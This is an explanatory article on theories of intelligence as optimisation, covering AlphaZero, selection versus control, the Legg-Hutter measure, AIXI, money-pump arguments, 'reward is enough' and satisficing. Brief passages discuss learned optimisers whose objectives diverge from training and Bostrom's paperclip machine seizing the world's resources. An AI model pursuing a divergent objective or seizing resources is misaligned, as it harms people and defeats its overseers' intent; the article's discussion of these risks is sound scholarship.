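# Alternatives to intelligence as optimisation, and the prospects for a rigorous theory of intelligence

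## What intelligence and optimisation mean in this debate

Optimisation means trying to find or bring about whatever scores best by some standard. An engineer optimises a wing by adjusting its shape to minimise drag, and a delivery firm optimises its route by looking for the shortest one that reaches all its customers. Much theory in artificial intelligence (AI) treats intelligence as a general ability to optimise. On this view, an intelligent system acts to achieve its goals, and a more intelligent one achieves them more fully or in more kinds of situation. Legg and Hutter (2007) collected definitions from psychologists and, in *Universal Intelligence*, condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

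Other researchers think the optimisation view leaves out or misdescribes what makes a system intelligent. Some emphasise doing well with little time, memory and experience. Others emphasise the body, the way living things maintain themselves, childhood, the arrangement of a mind's parts, or exploration without a goal. It is an open question whether any of these accounts, or the optimisation view, can become a rigorous theory with exact definitions and testable predictions. Part of the difficulty is that "optimisation" refers to several different things, which a chess program can illustrate.

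### The parts of a chess program

AlphaZero is a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned chess by playing against itself, starting from random play and the rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported that it reached a superhuman level within 24 hours and lost none of the 100 games in a match against Stockfish, then a world-champion program.

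The program is an *agent*, a system that observes and acts. Its *environment* is everything it observes and acts on, which here means the board, the rules and the opponent. A *policy* is the rule that turns what an agent has observed into actions. AlphaZero contains a neural network that takes a position s and outputs a probability for each move a, written Pr(a|s). This is a policy, which might play the knight move with probability 0.6, the pawn move with probability 0.3, and so on. These terms are deliberately general. As Legg and Hutter point out, they describe the roles of agent and environment but not how either works, so they apply to a person pushing buttons on a keyboard as well as to a neural network.

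An *objective* is a rule that ranks outcomes from better to worse. In chess, a win is better than a draw, and a draw is better than a loss. A *reward* is a number that a learning system receives and is trained to increase. AlphaZero receives +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, so its reward matches the objective, but the two can differ. If a programmer wants a program to win but rewards it for each piece it captures, the program will tend to learn to capture pieces, even when that doesn't help it win.

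A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes to represent an agent's preferences, including its preferences among gambles. On AlphaZero's scale, a certain draw is worth 0, and so is a coin-flip between winning and losing. A champion who needs only a draw to keep the title ranks the three results in the same order, but would never accept the coin-flip over a certain draw. The champion's utility function might therefore assign 1 to a win, 0.9 to a draw and −1 to a loss. Because of this preference, the champion plays differently from AlphaZero.

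The objective applies only to finished games, so a program needs another way to judge positions during play. The standard solution combines a search function, which looks ahead through possible moves, with an evaluation function, which gives each position a numerical score. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, traces this approach to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. AlphaZero uses its network to evaluate a position by estimating the expected result v. These estimates are good enough for the search to be highly selective. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined about 70 million.

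### Selection and control

Abram Demski argued in the essay *Selection vs Control* that people use "optimisation" for two kinds of process and make mistakes by confusing the two.

*Selection* constructs candidates one after another, gets a score for each, and outputs the best it has found. Demski's model case is simulated annealing, a search method that makes random changes to a trial solution and mostly keeps the improvements. A poor candidate along the way wastes some computing time but does no other harm, because only the final output matters.

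*Control* steers a single course of events, such as the one flight of a heat-seeking missile. The missile's sensors detect where the target is, its fins respond, and each adjustment changes what is still possible afterwards. The simplest example is a thermostat, which switches the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough, without comparing possible outcomes. Demski puts plants in the same category, as very complex thermostats. They achieve complicated things in complicated surroundings, though nothing in them appears to represent a target.

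The distinction matters most when someone tries to measure how much a system optimises. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed in the essay *Optimization* that an optimising process is stronger the smaller the target it can hit in a large space of possibilities. For a selection process this is fairly objective, since anyone can inspect the space and the scoring rule and compare the chosen candidate with a random one. A controller realises only one possibility, so an observer has to supply the others by asking what would have happened otherwise. The observer may also have to guess the objective, because the controller need not contain a statement of it.

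A chess program involves both selection and control. It is a controller during a game, since it plays the game once and every move counts, but it chooses each move by running a selection process over many continuations. Demski observes that the best known way to build a powerful controller is to put a search inside it, and that one can then judge the system either by how it fares in real games or by how well its search finds moves that its own evaluation rates highly. A program with a flawless search but a poor evaluation function would do well on the second measure and still lose its games.

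Demski does not claim that the line between selection and control is sharp. A row of slot machines with unknown odds has features of both. The machines, like the candidates in a selection process, stay the same whatever the player does. But the player wins or loses real money on every pull, so the problem still looks to Demski like one of control. Demski ends the essay by allowing that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system, and that some systems, such as game-playing programs, call for both.

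An *optimiser*, in the broad sense, is a process that itself searches for or steers towards outcomes that score highly on an objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses the word more narrowly, for systems that internally search through possibilities using an objective they explicitly represent. That definition excludes thermostats and plants. It suits an investigation of when a trained network might contain a search of its own, but using it here would settle by definition some of the questions on which theories of intelligence disagree.

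### Optimisers and the things they produce

An *optimised system* is the product of an optimiser, and need not be an optimiser itself. Natural selection made the bird's wing very good at producing lift, because over many generations variants that flew better left more descendants. The wing compares no shapes and corrects no course, though the bird that steers with it is a controller, and so an optimiser in the broad sense. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle extremely well because a human designer searched for a tool that would. An optimised system also need not be optimal. Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla. Almost no arrangement of its atoms would make a working car, so a great deal of optimisation went into it, but better cars are still possible.

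An optimiser sometimes produces another optimiser, and the two may have different objectives. Roughly speaking, evolution favours whatever spreads an organism's genes. It produced human brains, which can plan and pursue aims, and some people use that ability to decide against having children. Hubinger and colleagues offer this as an analogy and warn against relying on it too heavily, but it shows that an optimiser need not share the objective of the process that produced it.

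The same separation applies to neural networks. A network is a large formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its *weights*. Training adjusts them to reduce a *loss*, a measure of error. AlphaZero's loss is

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

where z is the actual result of a game and v the result the network predicted, so the first term penalises bad predictions. In the second term p holds the network's move probabilities and π the probabilities that the slower search arrived at, and the term shrinks as the first come to resemble the second. The last term discourages large weights θ. The training procedure, gradient descent, works out which small change to each weight would lower l, makes the change, and repeats. For AlphaZero it did so 700,000 times. Training is therefore an optimiser without question, and in Demski's terms a selection process, since the half-trained networks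 along the way matter only as steps towards the last.

Once training stops, the weights no longer change. When the network runs, it takes in a position, performs a fixed series of calculations, and outputs move probabilities. These calculations do not use the loss. The fact that the network was trained this way does not show whether it is an optimiser when it runs.

In chess, researchers can measure how much search contributes by switching it off. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine built on AlphaZero's method. It scored 2858 with search on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, and 2292 when it simply played the move its policy network rated highest. Search added more than 500 points, but the engine still played strong chess without it. The same researchers also trained a network to imitate Stockfish's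 estimates of how good each move is, using some 15 billion estimates for positions from ten million human games. The trained network scores each legal move and plays the highest-scoring one, without playing out any continuations. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Memory cannot account for this, since almost every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. Stockfish had done the searching beforehand, and training had stored much of the benefit in the network's weights. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) also describes a newer Leela network as playing at grandmaster level from its policy alone.

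Training may still have built a search into such networks, even though no programmer wrote one. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner and colleagues, 2024) found that Leela's network represents later moves of a winning line and that these representations affect its choice of move. The study did not test whether the network compares several lines, which would make the process a search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) then found evidence that the network does consider alternative lines and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, though how far it looks depends heavily on the position.

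### Three claims in one slogan

A person who says that intelligence is optimisation may be making any of three claims.

The *definition claim* is that being intelligent means being good at optimising. Legg and Hutter's sentence is one version of this claim. Yudkowsky's "Intelligence is efficient optimization" is another, and it takes account of the resources a system uses.

The *explanation claim* is that the best theory of an intelligent system explains its behaviour by an objective it pursues. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a game against Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. An ordinary player cannot predict Deep Blue's moves, but can predict with confidence that it will win. Knowing the objective gives a forecast that would otherwise require simulating the whole machine.

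The *forecast claim* is that systems behave more like optimisers of a single consistent objective as they grow more capable. *Coherence* is the degree to which a system's choices fit one consistent set of preferences. A system that would swap A for B, B for C and C for A again is incoherent, and the claim is that greater capability tends to remove such loops. Something like this claim underlies the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, retold in Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, in which a superintelligent machine told to make paper clips takes over the world's resources to make more of them. A machine with conflicting tendencies would be much less likely to do this.

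Leela's network shows how someone could accept one of these claims and reject another. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) gave the network chess puzzles with one clearly winning move and worked out which move it would have chosen if the calculation had stopped at each layer. They collected 8,648 positions in which an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the final output favoured another, usually a quieter and safer one. The training targets did not favour safe play in these positions. When the researchers ran the search that generates those targets, it put on average 93.1% of its weight on the winning move. But when they altered the network's internal activity so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had been getting wrong.

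Someone who holds the definition claim can call the network intelligent at chess because it wins a great many games. The same person can reject the explanation claim for it, because "it is trying to win" predicts the wrong move in thousands of positions where "it has a habit of playing safe" predicts the right one. A defender of the explanation claim can fairly reply that the network solved 88.6% of an ordinary set of puzzles, so the objective predicts most of what it does, and does so very simply. How to weigh that simplicity against the exceptions is a real disagreement about explanation, but it doesn't affect the definition.

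Other combinations of these claims are possible. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes AI systems as having motivations because this helps to predict what they do, but denies that it implies a coherent long-term goal. One of its examples is the motivation that an opening bracket in computer code should be followed by a closing one. Redwood's position is a modest form of the explanation claim without the forecast. A critic may also accept the forecast but refuse to call a mechanical optimiser intelligent. Yudkowsky answers that the optimiser is just as dangerous whatever it is called.

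The dispute matters in practice because people's expectations of advanced AI follow from their view of intelligence. In a public debate, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that the quest for true AI is an existential risk, and Melanie Mitchell, also a computer scientist, argued that it is not. According to *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, much of the argument was about the word "intelligence". Mitchell held that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people meant by an incomplete instruction. Views of intelligence also affect what scientists look for in minds. Mitchell (2024) contrasts the picture common in AI, of an individual agent maximising a reward, with the view of most cognitive scientists, who would look for a mixture of general and specialised abilities, most of them suited to a particular evolutionary niche, rather than a single quantity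 that can be turned up or down.

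## The case that intelligence is optimisation

To turn their one-sentence definition into a formula, Legg and Hutter had to specify what counts as a goal, which environments belong in the "wide range", and how to combine an agent's results across them.

### The Legg-Hutter measure

A tester can explain a goal to a person, but not to a fly or an arbitrary program. Legg and Hutter therefore do what animal trainers do and reward good behaviour. In each cycle the agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The agent always aims to collect as much reward as possible, but the environment's rules determine which behaviour brings reward. A chess environment rewards wins, and a maze rewards reaching the exit. Legg and Hutter allow that a system might be intelligent without having any objective, but they argue that nobody could observe such intelligence and that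 it would make no practical difference.

The score of an agent π in an environment μ is V(π, μ), its expected total reward over the interaction. No environment may give a total reward of more than 1, so V lies between 0 and 1.

The range includes every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. It covers any game or job that someone could program and, as far as physicists know, the universe. Since there are infinitely many such environments, an average can't weight them all equally. Legg and Hutter give more weight to the simpler ones, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. IQ tests rely on the same principle. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, and an examiner would mark 58 wrong, even though the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives 2, 4, 6, 8 for k = 1 to 4 and 58 for k = 5.

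The measure of simplicity is *Kolmogorov complexity*, written K(μ): the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment on some fixed general-purpose computer, the *reference machine*. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A random string of the same length almost certainly needs a program about as long as itself. Each extra bit of program halves an environment's weight, which is therefore 2^(−K(μ)). An agent's universal intelligence is the weighted sum of its scores:

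Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every computable environment μ.

Here is the calculation for two agents, pretending that only two environments exist:

| | Complexity | Weight | Agent A earns | Agent B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Environment 2 | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Agent A scores 0.9/4 + 0.1/32, or about 0.228. Agent B scores 0.5/4 + 1.0/32, or about 0.156. B earns more reward altogether, but A does better in the simpler environment, which has eight times the weight.

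Legg and Hutter checked that the formula ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random comes near the bottom. One that keeps a table of which action has worked best after each observation does better, and better still if it remembers more of its history or plans two steps ahead. Deep Blue scores below even the basic table-keeper because it can only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. Legg and Hutter don't know how a human would score. They suggest that people might not do very well compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for human senses. Such a result would be awkward for a definition of intelligence, but consistent with the aim of not favouring humans.

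The score depends only on performance, so a machine that did brilliantly by looking up its answers in an impossibly large table would count as highly intelligent. Legg and Hutter accept this. They also see no need to account separately for understanding or consciousness, because the measure already includes any improvement these make to an agent's performance in some environment.

The measure isn't meant to reward luck. Legg and Hutter imagine a stranger who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" for each. "Yes" wins the note and "No" loses it, but the stranger will shoot anyone who answers "Yes" in the thirteenth round. An intelligent player notices the pattern, has no way of knowing about the gun, and dies answering "Yes", while a player too dim to notice the pattern may survive. Weighting worlds by simplicity still favours the intelligent player on average, because worlds in which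 a pattern continues are usually simpler than worlds in which it breaks at round thirteen.

### AIXI, the ideal agent

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000. It chooses each action as follows:

1. It treats every possible program as a hypothesis about the environment, and gives a program of length ℓ the starting weight 2^(−ℓ).
2. It drops each program that would not have produced what it has observed so far.
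3. For each action open to it, it works out the total reward to expect up to some final cycle, averaging over the remaining programs by weight and assuming that it will also choose well at every later step.
4. It takes the action with the highest expected total, observes the result, and repeats the process.

Hutter's *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) compresses this into one line. With a for actions, o for observations and r for rewards, AIXI's action in cycle k is

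aₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)).

The last sum covers every program q that fits the history. The alternating "max" and "Σ" stand for the agent's choices and the environment's possible responses, from now until the final cycle m.

AIXI explores when doing so raises its expected total reward, even though its formula has no term for curiosity. Suppose it faces two levers and only two programs still fit the evidence. In both programs, the left lever gives a reward of 0.5 per pull. The right lever gives nothing in the 3-bit program and 1 per pull in the 5-bit program. The programs' weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so AIXI assigns them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. With one pull left, the right lever's expected reward is only 0.2, so AIXI pulls the left. With ten pulls left, staying on the left gives a total of 5. Trying the right lever first gives a total of 10 if it is rewarded, and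 4.5 if it isn't, because AIXI then uses the left lever for the other nine pulls. The expected total is 5.6, so AIXI tries the right lever.

No computer can run AIXI, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, but cut-down versions can be run. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) reports that one of them learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. Hutter calls the framework the first sound and complete mathematical theory of rational intelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by a Google DeepMind group that includes Legg and Hutter, is more modest about the framework's practical use. It compares the framework to thermodynamics, which sets limits for engines but doesn't tell anyone how to build one. It also points out that AIXI is a learner, so it should be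 compared with the whole procedure that trains a language model, not with the finished model. A more specialised method may beat AIXI on a narrow set of tests. Even as an ideal, AIXI is limited because it cannot represent itself as part of the world it acts in, a problem discussed in "Theories now under construction".

### The choice of reference machine

Program length depends on the programming language. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) notes that a reference machine resembling Lisp would make environments built from lists simple, while one resembling Prolog would do the same for environments built from logical rules. Another machine might swap the two complexities in the table above. Agent B would then become the more intelligent, though neither agent had changed, because A would score 0.9/32 + 0.1/4, or about 0.053, and B would score 0.5/32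 + 1.0/4, or about 0.266.

A theorem limits how much the choice of machine can change any complexity. Each machine can run a translator for the other's programs, so the change is at most the length of the translator. This is reassuring for pure prediction, because switching machines adds only a limited number of errors. It is much less reassuring for intelligence scores, because a difference of three bits multiplies or divides a weight by eight, which was enough to reverse the ranking in the example.

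Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how serious the problem is. Their central construction, a "dogmatic" machine, makes one frightening hypothesis very simple and so gives it a large prior weight. In the lever example, the hypothesis might be that anyone who touches the right lever will never receive another reward. If it has 99% of the weight, trying the right lever is worth at most 0.1 over ten pulls, against 5 for staying on the left, so AIXI never tries it. For an agent that stays on the left, the hypothesis predicts the same observations as the others, so no observation ever makes it less credible.

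Leike and Hutter proved that such a machine exists for every computable policy, and that it makes AIXI follow the policy for as long as the expected reward stays above a chosen threshold. An AIXI built on one machine can therefore score close to the minimum when measured with another, and any computable policy, even doing nothing, scores close to the maximum on some machine. Hutter had earlier proved that no agent can beat AIXI in one environment without doing worse in another, but this turned out not to favour AIXI, because the same is true of every policy in this very large class of environments. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence, a criticism that carries particular weight because Hutter invented AIXI.

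The usual reply is that these machines are contrived and that natural ones would give largely similar results. Legg and Veness tested this with a minimal programming language of eight symbols. They used randomly generated programs as environments and ran most of their agents on 10,000 samples. With long enough trials, the ranking was as they expected, from random play at zero, through simple learning methods, up to the cut-down AIXI. Small changes to the machine did not alter the ranking. This is encouraging, but they tried only one basic language and say that others need testing.

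Nobody has found a definition of "natural" that would settle the matter. One proposal is to require short translators between the chosen machine and some standard one. Leike and Hutter answer that this only moves the choice to the standard machine. Their own figures also suggest that the requirement would exclude too few machines, since a dogmatic machine with a threshold of 1/1,024 needs only about 10 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. Another response is to make the agent explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that this can ease the problem for AIXI, but it does not fix the measure. Leike and Hutter describe an exploring agent that eventually does well on average whatever the machine, but only by taking actions that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

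Another objection is that the measure favours simple environments too heavily. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) observes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, while an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. Legg and Veness found the problem less serious than it sounds. In their sample, programs of up to 10 symbols made up almost 40% of the total, so longer programs carried most of the weight, and by 30 symbols many environments looked incomprehensible to them. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a basis for defining intelligence.

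Genewein and colleagues consider restricting the measure to tasks that people care about, but warn that a strict cut-off would destroy many of AIXI's guarantees. As a gentler option, they suggest picking a reference machine that makes the relevant environments simple. Legg and Veness had imagined such a machine, with three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in. This connects the two objections, because choosing a reference machine amounts to deciding which worlds an intelligent agent ought to be ready for, and we can't decide that by mathematics alone.

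### Optimisation power in bits

Yudkowsky's essay *Measuring Optimization Power* defines optimisation power for a single outcome instead of an average over all environments. The definition requires a ranking of the possible outcomes and a way to measure what share of them any set contains. Optimisation power is then the negative base-2 logarithm of the share of outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved.

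A machine with ten on-off switches, for example, has 1,024 settings. An engineer who finds the best one has hit a target of 1 in 1,024, which is 10 bits of optimisation. Finding one of the best 32 counts as 5 bits. Bits from independent tasks add up, so finding the best setting on each of two such machines counts as 20 bits, a target of about one in a million.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, which reviews several proposals, accounts for what would have happened anyway by including a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action. If a machine drifts to its best setting half the time when left alone, an engineer who gets it there has added only 1 bit of optimisation.

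Measuring optimisation in bits does not take difficulty into account. If pressing a button produces the best of a million outcomes, pressing it counts as about 20 bits, however easy it was. In the discussion of *Measuring Optimization Power*, a commenter considers draughts, which one program now plays with provable correctness, and asks whether perfect play takes any optimisation power if it is as mechanical as water running downhill. The natural answer is that bits measure how unlikely a result would otherwise be, regardless of how impressive the method was.

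Equating bits with intelligence is a problem because a program that blindly tries every setting also scores all 10 bits. Yudkowsky's full definition of intelligence is therefore "efficient cross-domain optimization". Natural selection and an aircraft engineer can both produce good wings, but natural selection is far less efficient because it takes vastly longer. "Cross-domain" excludes a specialist like Deep Blue.

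Legg and Hutter deliberately left efficiency out. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person for having a smaller brain. But Yudkowsky's formula has no rule for weighing one domain against another, or an hour of thought against a tonne of steel. Legg and Hutter at least have an exact rule for combining domains, though it depends on the reference machine.

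### The money-pump argument

Legg and Hutter's measure and AIXI both assume that a good agent maximises the expected value of a single number. Economists and philosophers support this assumption with an argument that doesn't depend on any particular goal.

Suppose Ann prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent to swap a fruit for one she prefers. She has an apple. A trader sells her a cherry for the apple and a cent, then a banana for the cherry and a cent, then the apple for the banana and a cent. She has her apple again but is three cents poorer, and she would make the same trades again. Ann is a *money pump*. She can avoid this by making her preferences *transitive*, so that if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she also prefers X to Z.

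A similar trick works with gambles. Bob prefers Rome to Paris, but he prefers a coin-flip between Paris and staying at home to a coin-flip between Rome and staying at home. If he starts with the Rome gamble, in which heads means Rome, he will pay a cent to exchange it for the Paris gamble. If the coin then lands heads, he pays another cent to change Paris to Rome. If it lands tails, he stays at home. Either way, he ends up where the original gamble would have put him, minus a cent or two. Bob breaks *independence*, the rule that mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, should not change which of the two an agent prefers.

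In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences are transitive and independent, and also satisfy two conditions called completeness and continuity, then there is a utility function u such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. A gamble's expected utility is Σ p·u, the sum over its outcomes of each outcome's probability p times its utility u. The agent need not calculate expected utilities for its choices to match those of an agent that does.

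One of the argument's weak points is its assumption that agents accept each trade that looks good at the time. If Ann foresees the whole sequence, she may refuse the first offer and keep her circular preferences. Defenders have designed sequences that exploit some agents who look ahead, but they generally assume that the agent reconsiders at each step instead of sticking to a plan.

*Completeness* requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Carla may find a legal and a musical career impossible to compare, even after someone adds $1,000 to the legal salary. If she gives up the better-paid legal job for the musical one, and then the musical one for the legal job at its original salary, she has lost $1,000 for nothing. But she can avoid this loss without having complete preferences if she never takes an option that is worse than one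 she has already given up.

*Continuity* requires that a small enough chance of a terrible outcome can be worth taking for a modest gain. Someone who refuses to accept any added risk of death, however tiny, for a dollar violates this condition, but no trader can turn the refusal into a guaranteed profit.

The argument also assumes a fixed description of the outcomes. If Ann can count an apple she has traded for as different from the apple she began with, her preferences no longer form a loop. Redescribing outcomes in this way leads to the objection that any behaviour maximises some utility function, which the section "Whether every system can be described as an optimiser" examines.

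There is still a good reason to avoid some kinds of inconsistency. It supports the forecast claim only if training, competition or self-correction will remove such inconsistencies as systems become more capable. It supports the definition claim less, because a consistent agent can still be incompetent. A chess player who always prefers winning to drawing, and drawing to losing, has consistent preferences but may still lose every game.

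### Reward is enough

AIXI maximises reward with unlimited computing power. In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that maximising reward also explains the intelligence of ordinary animals and machines. All four specialise in *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a reward.

Sutton's earlier "reward hypothesis", quoted in McGill University lecture slides, is that one can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. The 2021 hypothesis extends this idea from goals to abilities. Under it, perception, knowledge, social intelligence, language, generalisation and imitation all arise because they help an agent to earn reward.

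The paper gives the example of a squirrel rewarded for avoiding hunger. To do this well in a real forest, the squirrel needs perception to recognise good nuts, planning to decide where to hide them, memory to find them again, and some social intelligence to mislead thieves. It does not need a separate objective for each ability. AI researchers had often set separate goals, such as object recognition for vision and next-word prediction for language. According to another set of slides from McGill University, where Precup teaches, this made it hard to put the pieces together. The slides present the paper as a thought experiment about whether maximising reward could be one problem that contains all the others. The paper concludes that a powerful enough reinforcement learner in a rich enough environment could develop general intelligence.

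Critics objected that this explains too little. According to TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), the claim is so vague that it is almost meaningless, and the paper repeats it without specific evidence. This objection has some merit, because if every useful ability counts as a product of reward, finding one does not test the theory. *Reward is not enough* (Glukhov, 2022) argues that reward maximisation fails to explain the listed abilities, and traces the idea to behaviourist psychology and to economists' picture of humans as rational maximisers. The hypothesis does make a definite engineering prediction, though, which is that a system will develop these abilities without a separate training objective for each, and researchers can try to build such a system.

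The main published reply, *Scalar reward is not enough*, came from Peter Vamplew and colleagues, who study learning with several objectives. They accept that intelligent agents maximise reward but deny that a single number, a *scalar*, can represent it. They argue for a separate reward for each need an animal has to balance, such as food and safety.

A small example shows why this could matter. One plan gives an animal 10 units of food and no safety, another gives 10 of safety and no food, and a third gives 4 of each. If the animal scores plans by adding food and safety with fixed weights that sum to 1, it always picks one of the extreme plans, because at least one of them scores 5 or more and the balanced plan scores 4. If it instead scores each plan by whichever need is worse served, it picks the balanced plan.

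A defender of scalar reward can answer that the designer should apply that rule first and then give the result as a single number. This works only if the reward can depend on how much food and safety the animal has had so far. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), which Precup and Singh co-wrote, proves a related limit on rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. Suppose a robot must turn left in one of two rooms and right in the other, and either room can be the one where it turns left. If a reward makes both solutions optimal, then both turns are optimal in each room, so turning left in both is optimal too. No reward of this kind can therefore describe the task. A reward that also depends on the robot's history can, and Legg and Hutter's framework allows such rewards. So the dispute is partly about how much a designer may build into the single number.

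Vamplew's group also makes a safety argument, in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2022). When everything is combined into one total, a large enough gain in one respect can outweigh serious harm in another. So even if scalar reward is enough to produce intelligence, it may be a dangerous way to do so.

### Silver and Sutton in 2025 and 2026

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton argued that AI systems were running out of useful human data, and that future progress would come mainly from what systems learn through their own actions. They also argued that rewards should come from the world instead of a person's opinion of an answer. An assistant that helps someone get fit, for instance, might learn from the person's heart rate and sleep. The user's feedback could still change which measurements count.

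Sutton went further in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that year, saying that having a goal is the essence of intelligence. In his view, predicting the next word doesn't count as a goal because it doesn't involve trying to change the world. This is a strong form of the definition claim. By this definition, a system that only imitates text would not be really intelligent, however well it performs.

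Silver has since founded a company to pursue this idea. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Silver was leaving Google DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence, and had long believed that only reinforcement learning can produce AI that surpasses human knowledge. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin announced an investment by their firm, Sequoia, and described the planned system as a "superlearner" that will learn everything from its own experience, starting with basic movement, without pre-training or imitating humans. As investors they have reason to be enthusiastic, but Fortune confirmed in September that the company was still committed to reinforcement learning as its route to superintelligence.

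AlphaZero's self-play is the best precedent for this plan, but in chess it had exact rules, a clear reward and as many practice games as it needed, none of which are available in most real-world situations.

Recent results also count against the idea that human data holds AI back. Genewein and colleagues list achievements of current systems, including a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force. The proof went beyond what any human knew, and it came from language models that first learned from human writing. Those models were also trained with reinforcement learning, so the result isn't an argument against reward, but it does suggest that a system can start by imitating people and still surpass them.

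Other supporters of the optimisation view expect progress to continue along those lines. AIXI combines a universal predictor with a planner, and Genewein and colleagues suggest that training on huge amounts of text is a rough way of building the predictor. Planning and reinforcement learning would then supply the rest. On this account, next-word prediction is half of the ideal agent, whereas Sutton sees no goal in it.

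## Intelligence as doing well with limited resources and little experience

AIXI has unlimited time to think, and an agent's score on the Legg-Hutter measure doesn't depend on how much computation it uses. Some economists, psychologists and AI researchers think this is the wrong starting point. With unlimited computing power, a short program could play perfect chess by checking every possible game. These researchers see intelligence as what a system needs when it can't check every possibility, because it has to act soon, with a small memory and little experience.

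### Satisficing

Herbert Simon, an American economist and one of the founders of AI, began this line of thought in the 1950s. Economists at the time described a rational person as someone who lists all the options, works out the consequences of each and takes the best. Simon objected that no real person or firm has the information or the computing capacity to do this. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he described a simpler procedure, which he soon named *satisficing*. A person decides what would be good enough, looks at options one at a time, and takes the first that qualifies. The standard, or *aspiration level*, rises if good options are easy to find and falls if they are hard to find.

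Satisficing doesn't need a single scale of value. Someone looking for a flat can insist on a rent below £1,200 and a commute under 40 minutes without deciding how many pounds each minute saved is worth. An animal that needs both food and safety could similarly set a minimum for each, which is one way around the difficulty that Vamplew and colleagues raised about scalar rewards.

In *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), Simon considered how little a creature needs to survive. His imaginary animal needs only food and wanders at random over a plain until it sees some. Let p be the share of points that hold food, d the number of paths leading from each point, and v the number of moves the animal can see ahead. Each move then brings roughly d^v new points into view, and the probability that none of them holds food is (1 − p)^(d^v).

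Suppose that one point in 1,000 holds food, that ten paths lead from each point, and that the animal sees three moves ahead. It finds nothing on a given move with probability 0.999^1000, or about 0.37. If it can make ten such moves before starving, it starves with probability 0.37^10, or about 1 in 22,000. The animal needs no map, plan or utility function to survive this well. But if food is ten times scarcer, the same animal starves more than a third of the time. The success of a simple procedure depends as much on the surroundings as on the procedure.

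### Simple rules and new data

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer turned this idea into a research programme. In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (1996), Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein studied a quiz question: which of two German cities has more inhabitants? The player can use nine yes-or-no clues, or *cues*, such as whether a city is the national capital or has a football team in the top league. A cue's *validity* is the share of correct answers it gives among the pairs of cities that it separates. The rule they called "take the best" works as follows:

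1. If you recognise only one of the cities, choose it.
2. Otherwise, look up the cue with the highest validity among those you haven't tried.
3. If one city has the feature and the other doesn't, stop and choose the city that has it.
4. If the cue doesn't separate the cities, go back to step 2. If no cues are left, guess.

Being the national capital has a validity of 1.00, being an exhibition site 0.91, and having a top-league team 0.87. If neither city is the capital or an exhibition site, but only one has a top-league team, the rule chooses that city and ignores the other six cues, even if all six favour the other city.

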